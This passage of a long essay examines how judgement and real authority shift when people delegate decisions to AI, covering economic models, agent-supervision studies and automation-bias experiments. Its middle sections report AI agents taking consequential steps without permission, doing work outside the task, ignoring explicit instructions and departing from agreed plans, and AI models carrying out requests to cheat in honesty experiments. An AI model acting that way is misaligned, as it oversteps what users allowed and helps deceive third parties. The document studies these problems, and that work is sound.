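Few experiments have measured the two kinds of judgement separately from skill in carrying out a task. Agrawal and colleagues rely on an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool made the weaker debaters' arguments clearer, while the stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This fits the idea that the tool replaces skill in carrying out a task and makes judgement more valuable. However, the experiment recorded debating scores, some of which the economists interpret as judgement.

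The 2025 paper also explains why its authors doubt that machines will take over such work completely. Full automation relies on judgement fixed in advance, in a rule like head office's or in training data, and they argue that such judgement cannot adapt to an unusual case as a person can. Small weaknesses also add up when the work has many steps. A person who spots the next improvement 80% of the time makes four on average before missing one, while an automated system that spots it 72% of the time makes about 2.6. An automated system can still be the better choice if it is much cheaper or carries out each step much more reliably.

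They conclude from this that full automation becomes less attractive as tools improve, a result they call a paradox. The reason is that a person with a better tool achieves more, while the automated system's judgement stays fixed. They cite research showing that banks employed more people after cash machines arrived, and that the American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching.

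The paradox depends on improving the tool without improving the automated system. With current AI, the two are often the same model, used with or without a person, so improving one usually improves both. The economists also assume that an automated system's judgement can at best equal a person's, which excludes the case that would most threaten their conclusion, a system with better judgement. And because their theory fixes all the judgement beforehand, it poorly describes an AI agent that revises its plan as results come in. They acknowledge part of this when they write that generative AI provides "aspects of both types of judgment".

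### Can a machine learn judgement from people?

In a footnote to the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They considered this reasonable because AI at the time had no way to work out what people value, beyond simple experiments in closed settings.

In the same chapter, the economists accept that people can put judgement into machines, as engineers do when they program a self-driving car's responses. They speculate that machines will take over the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and may also take over the most obscure ones, where nobody can do better than follow a default rule. People would then handle the situations in between, which are frequent enough to predict but too rare for anyone to have programmed a response. But others can study the judgements people make there and try to program those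 too.

Agrawal and colleagues point out in the conclusion of the 2018 paper that every human intervention becomes data for the machine. Suppose the officer keeps refusing recommended loans because the new business would ruin another of the bank's borrowers. After enough refusals, the system may learn to recognise such cases and stop recommending the loans, which replaces part of her judgement with a prediction. In a review of the economists' book *Prediction Machines* on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter (2019) thought this process could eventually automate most judgement, with AI predicting what a person would say after analysing the situation carefully. He was writing about what might happen many decades later.

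The 2018 paper names three limits to this process. Some events, such as American presidential elections, are too rare for a machine to learn from. Privacy can also keep data from the machine, so people have to fill the gaps with judgement. Finally, the machine needs people willing to train it, and employees who expect it to replace them have a reason to sabotage the training.

These limits have weakened since 2018 but have not disappeared. A situation that is rare at one bank may be common in the text used to train a language model, which includes many discussions of what people value and why. A borrower who withholds information also withholds it from the loan officer, although the officer may be able to find it out in conversation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson agree that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, but they report in *Building pro-worker artificial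 intelligence* (2026) that companies increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert work. An officer who does her job well produces the examples the company needs, so the company can often train the AI without her consent. Acemoglu and colleagues want laws to give workers more control over how companies use their expertise.

Another problem is that the 2018 paper defines judgement as an intervention that nobody can describe, because anything people can describe might become part of a machine's prediction. On this definition, whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as judgement. The claim that judgement stays with people then can't be refuted, but it no longer implies anything about how much of the decision they will keep.

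A defender of the economists can answer that predicting the officer's verdict is different from deciding what the bank should care about. If the bank has always ignored the effect of its loans on neighbouring shops and now decides that this matters, its past decisions will be a poor guide for the system, and somebody will have to update the system to reflect the new priority. The difference is real, but it matters only when people revise their values, which at a bank might happen once a year. A system that predicts the officer's verdicts well can handle the thousands of applications in between without her.

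### An experiment on choosing experiments

Scientific research is a hard test for the view that people will keep opportunity judgement, because researchers constantly have to decide what is worth trying next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models make these decisions. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model.

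To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model being tested proposed an experiment in words. A second AI model, the same in every run, coded and ran it, then reported the result so that the first model could decide what to try next. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip or 120 hours had passed. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but without AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

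The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. This figure is imprecise because there were so few tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly and steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

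The experts were still better in some respects. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and it found no invention absent from the existing literature. The experts' solutions contained no such inventions either, so this is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it seems.

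Economists who expect judgement to stay with people can reply that someone still set the objective. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems and decided how to score the answers, and they did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. In Gans's terms, people had already decided what counted as a good result, and the model searched for ways to get one. People also chose the conjectures for the mathematical results of 2026.

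Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this reply by hiding the scoring method in four of the tasks. The models had to work out what a good answer would look like, and nearly always built their own tests to measure progress. Their efficiency fell by about half. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, though the second comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. With only four tasks, the fall was not statistically significant. Still, it suggests that these models do much better when people give them a clear objective, and that they can make some progress towards one that people have only partly described.

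The reply about objectives is correct, but it leaves people with much less than the economists originally claimed. In the 2025 model, opportunity judgement is the one human ability that always becomes more valuable as tools improve. Choosing the next experiment is a clear example, and a machine now does this more efficiently than the experts on these tasks. If this extends to other work, people will be left mainly with deciding what outcomes are worth. That may be the most important part of a decision, but a few people can do it for everyone else, as the colleague at head office did when he wrote the bank's lending rule.

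The economists' own examples also suggest that judgement can stay with people but move from one person to another, which is little comfort to a radiologist or loan officer who loses it. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether radiologists will still be the right people to decide on a biopsy once machines read the scans, or whether that decision will pass to the treating physician or a new profession. In the 2025 paper, they describe how desktop publishing moved control from typesetters to editors.

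### The case for building tools around expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues also want people to keep exercising judgement, but they don't expect this to happen by itself. They argue that companies and governments can choose to build AI that makes human expertise more useful, and that markets currently produce too little such AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses a camera on the worker's hard hat to give him instructions at every step, so that almost anyone with a screwdriver can maintain a plane. Another analyses the mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests which tests to run, and lets him practise on realistic cases. He still needs training, but he can take on harder repairs than before. A third helps experienced mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only tools that create new tasks requiring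 new expertise, like the spacecraft tool, unambiguously good for workers. The second tool is a mixed case because it also lets beginners compete with more experienced mechanics.

Some real tools resemble the assistant. Schneider Electric has built one that compares photographs and descriptions of faulty electrical equipment with a large database of earlier faults, most of them documented by experienced electricians, and recommends repairs. Engineers can change its recommendations, and they reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time. At the United States patent office, examiners can pick out a relevant document and have AI search for similar ones, even if those use different terms. Acemoglu and colleagues call the patent tool pro-worker only tentatively, because it adds to examiners' expertise if they use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, but only saves labour if they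 do the same work faster.

Their argument that such tools have a future rests partly on reliability. An automated system has to be right almost all the time, but an assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong, because an expert can reject its bad suggestions. They also wrote in February 2026 that machines able to outperform people at most work were still distant, though they could not rule them out. The reliability argument weakens as AI systems make fewer mistakes, and agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a week. The argument also depends on the expert noticing which suggestions are bad.

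The argument about incentives doesn't depend on how capable AI is. If a company's profits rely on employees with rare knowledge, those employees can demand a larger share, so managers have a reason to make them replaceable even when this lowers total output. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and according to Acemoglu and colleagues, many of them see surpassing people at everything as their field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues propose remedies that include using public spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff, and changing American tax rules that make investing in software cheaper than hiring people. If they are right about these incentives, employers may take people's judgement out of a decision even where it is valuable, a possibility that the models of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave out.

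Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that the category of pro-worker AI is confused. Acemoglu and colleagues want tools that expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce. Gans points out that education has the same effect, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He adds that a technology's effects are hard to predict. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that an AI teaching aid would make teachers' skills more valuable, but it might equally allow less skilled people to teach well.

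Gans's objection is strong on pay, but it matters less for who makes the decision. An assistant that lets a beginner diagnose a fault may reduce what a senior mechanic can charge, but both still exercise judgement when they use it. A design that leaves the worker to follow instructions takes that judgement away. Acemoglu and colleagues find this difference between two existing products that they guess are technically similar. One is an assistant that helps cleaners plan and check their own work, and the other is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology", but admit they cannot tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

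## Who decides once a task has been delegated?

A loan officer who hands applications to an AI agent usually keeps the right to overturn its decisions. She can use that right only if she knows enough about an application to disagree with the agent, but she delegated the work to avoid studying every file. Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, modelled mathematically how a superior can keep formal authority but lose real authority.

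### Authority without information

In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that suits her best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project that suits him best. This is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts the proposal, but if neither is informed, they do nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her average payoff is

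*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the officer is the superior and an AI agent is her subordinate. The figures are invented. The best decision on an application is worth £100 to the bank, and the agent's proposal is worth £80 on average. The officer studies the files closely enough to find the best answer for 20% of applications, and the agent finds an answer for 90%. She therefore decides 20% of them, the agent decides 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), and 8% remain undecided. She may reverse any of the agent's decisions but has no grounds to do so.

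The model also explains why she doesn't investigate more. Finding the answer herself gains her (1 − *αe*)*B*, which is £28 per application here. If the agent found an answer only half the time, she would gain £60. A better agent therefore gives her less reason to investigate, and real authority passes to the agent without anyone changing the bank's rules.

This loss of control has a benefit when people delegate to other people. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates work harder when their superior interferes less, because their own proposals are more likely to be carried out. Aghion and Tirole also find that a company does best when its managers have slightly too many people to supervise, since an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. An officer gets little of this benefit from software, because software does not work harder when it is checked less.

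Urgency has a similar effect to overload. If the superior can start investigating only once she has a proposal, every day she spends investigating delays the project. She investigates less the sooner the project will stop being profitable, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves the proposal without investigating at all. A bank that promises small companies an answer within minutes puts its officers in this position, even if they formally have the authority to decide.

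### Choosing what to leave to the machine

Agrawal and colleagues adapted the idea to machines in their 2018 paper. They imagine a person with formal authority over many kinds of decision, which differ in how much her judgement could change the payoff. She can exercise judgement only in the kinds she monitors, and the machine decides the rest. The more kinds she monitors, the worse she becomes at noticing hidden costs in each.

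According to one formal result, a person who delegates decisions to a machine should monitor those where judgement matters most and leave everything below a certain cut-off to the machine. She gives up the decisions at the cut-off even though her judgement would still improve their outcomes, because attention spent on them would make her worse at the more important ones.

In one example, loan applications fall into ten classes. Perfect judgement is worth 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2, and so on up to 10 in class 10. The quality of the officer's judgement starts at 1 and falls by 0.08 for every class she monitors, so it is 0.92 if she monitors one class and 0.2 if she monitors all ten. She always monitors the most valuable classes first.

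| Classes monitored | Quality of judgement | Total value | Total value if classes 9 and 10 are three times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 16.0 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 20.5 | **49.4** |
| 4 | 0.68 | 23.1 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | **24.0** | 46.8 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 23.4 | 43.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 18.6 |

When all classes are equally frequent, she should monitor the top five. Their combined value is 40, and she achieves 60% of it. Adding class 5 would gain her 2.6 there, but she would lose 3.2 in the other five because her judgement in them would get worse. So she leaves class 5 to the machine. An auditor who looked only at class 5 would find mistakes she could have prevented and might call her careless, although she has used her attention as well as possible. A rule that made her review all ten classes would cut the value of her judgement by more than half.

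Now suppose that classes 9 and 10, the most difficult applications, become three times as frequent. The best number of classes for her to review falls from five to three, even though the work has become harder. She now leaves classes 6 and 7 to the machine, though nothing about them has changed. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that people give up more kinds of decision as the important kinds become more common. They add that the total amount of human judgement may rise or fall. In the example, she still reviews half of all applications, but they come from fewer classes.

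Better prediction can also lead the officer to delegate more. It will do so if greater accuracy does not make her judgement more valuable in the class at the cut-off. The bakery figures in the economists' payoff model meet this condition, where perfect prediction halved what her judgement added. If the condition fails, she may delegate more or less.

All of this assumes that the officer knows how much her judgement matters in each class before she opens a file. At a bank, she may know this only from a machine's score or summary, and an application with an unusual hidden cost can look routine. If the agent sorts the files, it partly controls which decisions she makes. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the person's judgement is accurate, though they acknowledge that real people have biases.

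Tomašev and colleagues treat the limit on attention as a practical problem of "span of control", the management term for how many workers one manager can supervise. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. They give no number because the answer depends on the task and on how serious mistakes would be, but they recommend closer and more expensive supervision for critical work. They also think the amount of human involvement should change with the situation. For example, an agent could call in a person when conditions become uncertain.

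### Giving the last word to the officer or to the AI

The officer in these models decides how to use her own attention, and her employer decides whether she or the AI has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study the employer's choice. In the adapted model, an AI finds the employer's preferred decision with probability *E*, and an employee can find it herself if she makes the effort. Whichever has the final say uses its own answer if it has one, and otherwise accepts the other's.

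The employee makes less effort when the AI has the final say, since her work often turns out to be unnecessary. She also makes less effort as the AI becomes more reliable, whoever has the final say. Athey and colleagues warn of people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

Invented figures can illustrate their equations. The best decision for the bank is worth 100 to it, and the officer's favourite is worth 90. The bank's best decision gives the officer half the personal benefit that her own favourite does. Her cost of effort takes a simple form under which she would always find the answer if she worked alone, so the bank earns 90 without AI.

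| Reliability of the AI (*E*) | AI has final say: officer finds answer | AI has final say: bank earns | Officer has final say: officer finds answer | Officer has final say: bank earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72.5 | 75% | 80.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 | 60% | 86.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 95.2 | 52.5% | 92.4 |

An AI that is right 80% of the time leaves the bank worse off than having no AI, because the AI doesn't make up for the officer's reduced effort. At 95%, the bank gains from the AI and should give it the final say. These results depend on how much the officer's effort changes as the AI improves. If it barely changed, a better AI would always help the bank.

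The right to decide therefore has some effect of its own in this model. With an AI that is 80% reliable, an officer with the final say finds the answer three times as often as one who only provides a backup. Her authority is partly real because she expects to use it and so has a reason to investigate.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might deliberately use a weaker AI than it could afford, to keep its staff attentive. In some cases it might even choose a biased AI whose recommendations employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid them. The paper contains no data on whether any company does this. A company whose competitors have better software may find it hard to keep using a weaker AI. The model also leaves out cases where an AI confidently makes a mistake, since its AI either finds a suitable decision or recommends nothing. In an article from Stanford Graduate School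 of Business (2020), Athey concluded more modestly that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

### What an instruction leaves open

In all these models, somebody chooses from a given set of options, but an AI agent often has to work out what the options are. The instruction to lend £20 million to small firms, for instance, leaves open whether to favour existing customers, how to treat incomplete accounts and when to consult the officer.

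Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways a delegator can give an agent more or less discretion. The objective may be detailed or broad, and an agent with a broad objective must divide it into smaller tasks, some of which it may pass to other agents. The delegator may allow full freedom in those smaller tasks or prescribe how to do them. She may monitor the work continuously, at intervals or only when an event triggers a check. When success is a matter of taste, as in logo design, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to keep giving feedback, because no instructions written beforehand can cover everything that person wants.

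Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they say, this zone includes nearly everything that does not conflict with the system's safety training or standing instructions. A permissible request can still be ambiguous enough that a careful employee would ask what the person meant. When agents delegate to other agents, each may pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person to confirm them.

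Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 separate failures in the Reddit posts they analysed. In 276 of them, an agent took a consequential step without seeking permission, while it asked when it should have gone ahead in only 81. In another 498, an agent did work outside the task. One user wanted an agent only to give advice, but it began rewriting the document. In effect, the agent had moved from adviser to delegated agent without the user choosing to let it.

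Besides failing when instructions were vague, agents ignored an explicit instruction in 863 of the failures and departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, in 763. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, users complained more about agents that kept running without making progress or used too many resources. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents may have become better at following instructions, which led people to give them larger tasks. When asked what they would do differently after a failure, experienced users most often said they would change the instructions. This may help, but only with gaps that the user has already discovered.

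### When the delegator prefers not to specify

A delegator sometimes benefits from not specifying everything. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a common test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one US cent per point reported. The true total was 35, so somebody who reported ten sixes earned 25 cents more than an honest participant.

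Of those who reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they had to instruct it:

- Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 3 when the die showed a 3. About 75% were honest.
- Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest. About 50% chose the honest set.
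- Some set a goal by turning a dial with seven positions, from maximising accuracy to maximising profit. Only about 15% chose accuracy alone.

Köbis and colleagues ran the experiment with 597 people, then again with 801 who could choose whether to delegate. The results among those who delegated were almost the same. The figure for the dial should be read with some caution, because six of its seven positions counted as some degree of cheating, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Their explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and setting a goal lets them benefit from false reports without asking for any particular one.

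People who delegate a task can keep some control over the result. A participant who set the dial to profit did not choose which rolls to misreport, but she got the result she wanted. She gave up control over the details and could more easily avoid thinking about them.

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and in the die task they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people. But AI models were more likely than human agents to comply with requests for complete cheating. Human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of these requests, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in a second task, where participants could underreport their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross.

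The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024, so these rates do not describe the systems people use in late 2026. The rates also come from only 55 requests in the die task and 76 in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most, but writing such a ban requires knowing in advance what form the cheating will take.

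The human agents' refusals matter because an employee who can object to a dishonest plan shares the decision with the manager. If the manager delegates to an AI agent that complies, no second person has to agree, and the manager has more control over whether the plan goes ahead. Delegating to AI can therefore increase a person's power over the overall result even as it reduces her part in the individual decisions.

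### How people delegate to agents now

The best evidence on everyday delegation comes from programming. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

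CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a post that reproduces the main findings, says the combination arises because experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not prove that they supervise more. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent has served well. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another reproduction of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that part of the change may reflect users setting up the product the way they like it.

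The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each user message led to about ten actions by Claude on average, rising to about 16 in sessions where Claude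 made most of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about a task's subject delegated more per message. A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often, which suggests they weren't delegating more out of carelessness. They may be better at writing instructions that leave only unimportant decisions to the AI.

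The split between planning and execution suggests that people still make the more important decisions, but the study counts decisions without measuring how much each one matters. The lending agent's choice between two inconsistent figures for the bakery's income would probably count as execution, yet it could determine whether the bakery gets its loan. The study also leaves out sessions in which nobody messages the agent while it works, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use.

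Users also pay far more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In August, the company stopped asking most individual subscribers and small teams to approve each action by default. A separate automated check now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions again.

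People usually say they want less than full automation, but they seldom want to exclude AI altogether. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about everyday tasks from nine areas of life. In 15% of their answers, participants wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate emotional support. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much they would delegate.

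Wheeler and colleagues also asked those who wanted some help from AI how it should do the task. Some wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final decision, which the researchers call bounded autonomy. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment and ask before confirming it. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override the AI's work. The other respondents may have taken this right for granted, since the question did not ask about it. Even so, the figure gives designers reason to doubt that users will demand control without prompting.

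### Abdication or supervision by exception?

These habits can be read as abdication that leaves users with only formal authority. Users have the right to refuse any action but rarely do, many turn off requests for approval, and few people mention a right of review when they describe what they want from AI.

They can also be read as supervision by exception, in which a person leaves routine matters to the agent and concentrates on those that need her. Good managers work this way, and the model with ten classes of application shows why it can be the best use of limited attention. Users reject 39% of plans and interrupt agents mid-task, so they are clearly not approving everything.

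Aghion and Tirole distinguish between a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate's decision stand and one who rubber-stamps it because she does not know enough to object. A superior with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. In small matters, she accepts decisions she knows she would have made differently, to encourage initiative. By this standard, a loan officer who notices that the agent's loan is slightly worse than the one she would have made, and allows it anyway, still has real authority, but she has lost it if she approves the loan without noticing.

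Approval rates alone cannot separate these cases. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A 97% approval rate could therefore reflect the user's influence, if the agent has learned what she will refuse, but it could equally mean that the commands are harmless or that she has stopped reading them. The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence of users' real authority, because it shows that they often disagree with the agent and act on it. But Mittal and colleagues report that agents departed from agreed plans, so approving a plan does not guarantee that the user controls the work.

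The cost of stepping in late matters too. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him afterwards at some cost. She then overrules him only if his mistake costs more than the reversal. If withdrawing a loan after payment would cost the bank £6,000, the officer will leave a £5,000 mistake alone even if she finds it. Before the money goes out, she could correct it for almost nothing. A programmer can often discard an agent's changes, so supervision by exception suits much of the work in the Claude Code studies better than it suits lending.

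Supervision by exception also requires someone or something to pick out the exceptions. In Claude Code, an automated check increasingly does this, and at a bank, the lending agent itself may do it. A bank officer who sees only the applications the agent refers to her may have real authority over those, but she has real authority over the rest only if she can find out about bad decisions the agent didn't report. She could do this by reading a random sample of the files, as the State Bank of India's control unit does with cheques.

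## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Checking a random sample of the agent's files protects the bank only if the officer recognises a bad decision when she reads one. Automation bias can lead her to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), for instance by refusing the bakery because the agent counted the one-off cost of an oven as a yearly expense. It can also lead her to miss something the agent failed to flag (an error of omission), such as an unpaid tax bill that appears in the accounts but not in the agent's summary.

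The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described both errors in the 1990s. In a flight simulator, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine because an automated message wrongly reported a fire, although their other instruments showed nothing unusual. In a laboratory version, some students monitored gauges with a computer aid that was usually right, and others monitored them without it. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it did not announce, and they obeyed it even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

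Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and traced both errors to attention. People with several tasks at once shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling, and some look straight at an instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it.

Recent experiments mostly study errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people follow it. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent. One proposal is to have an AI system stay silent when it is unsure, so that people think for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduces the harm overall but increases false negatives, where people overlook a real problem.

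### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT as they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

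Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

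Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer in place of her own reasoning, whereas someone who uses a calculator still reasons and hands over one step. The experiment does not quite establish this, because a participant who read the explanation carefully and was convinced would have given the same answer as one who did not think at all. The 79.8% also overstates the AI's influence, since the AI offered mistakes that many people make unaided. The 14-point drop from the unaided score is a better measure of the harm, although that average includes puzzles on which people never asked for help. In a second experiment, with 485 people, those who consulted the AI at least twice solved 20.4% of the puzzles when its answers were wrong, and 12.1% when they also had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle.

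Puzzles designed to mislead people may not predict how professionals behave in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed advice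 left doctors worse off than no advice.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people working with and without AI suggestions. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. On questions that the AI model got wrong, committees of three people were right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions and 20.6% of the time with them. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without suggestions, 61.7% with them) because committees that saw the suggestions did better on questions the model got right. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the lower accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to prove that the suggestions caused this difference.

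Pathologists have done much better. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist did worse by adopting its mistake in only 12 of those. This measure leaves out readings that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so it is not directly comparable with the 79.8%. The difference is still large, plausibly because the pathologist can see the tissue and has spent years learning to read it, while a person stuck on a puzzle has nothing to check the AI's answer against. A loan officer is somewhere in between, since she can read the accounts but cannot know whether the second shop will succeed.

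### Why wrong advice gets through

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a better agent gives the officer less reason to check its work. Suppose she takes half an hour to check an application fully and always finds any mistake. If the agent is wrong about 20 applications in 100, she works two and a half hours for each mistake she finds, but if it is wrong about 2 in 100, she works 25 hours. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved. It also cites March 2026 research on service workers, in which the main reason they didn't check AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

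People who follow wrong advice from AI rarely do so because they think it is infallible. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they checked at least some of the time. But people can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones to check.

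In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience to notice when an adviser is wrong. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some advisers were always right and others always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disputed the participant's answer.

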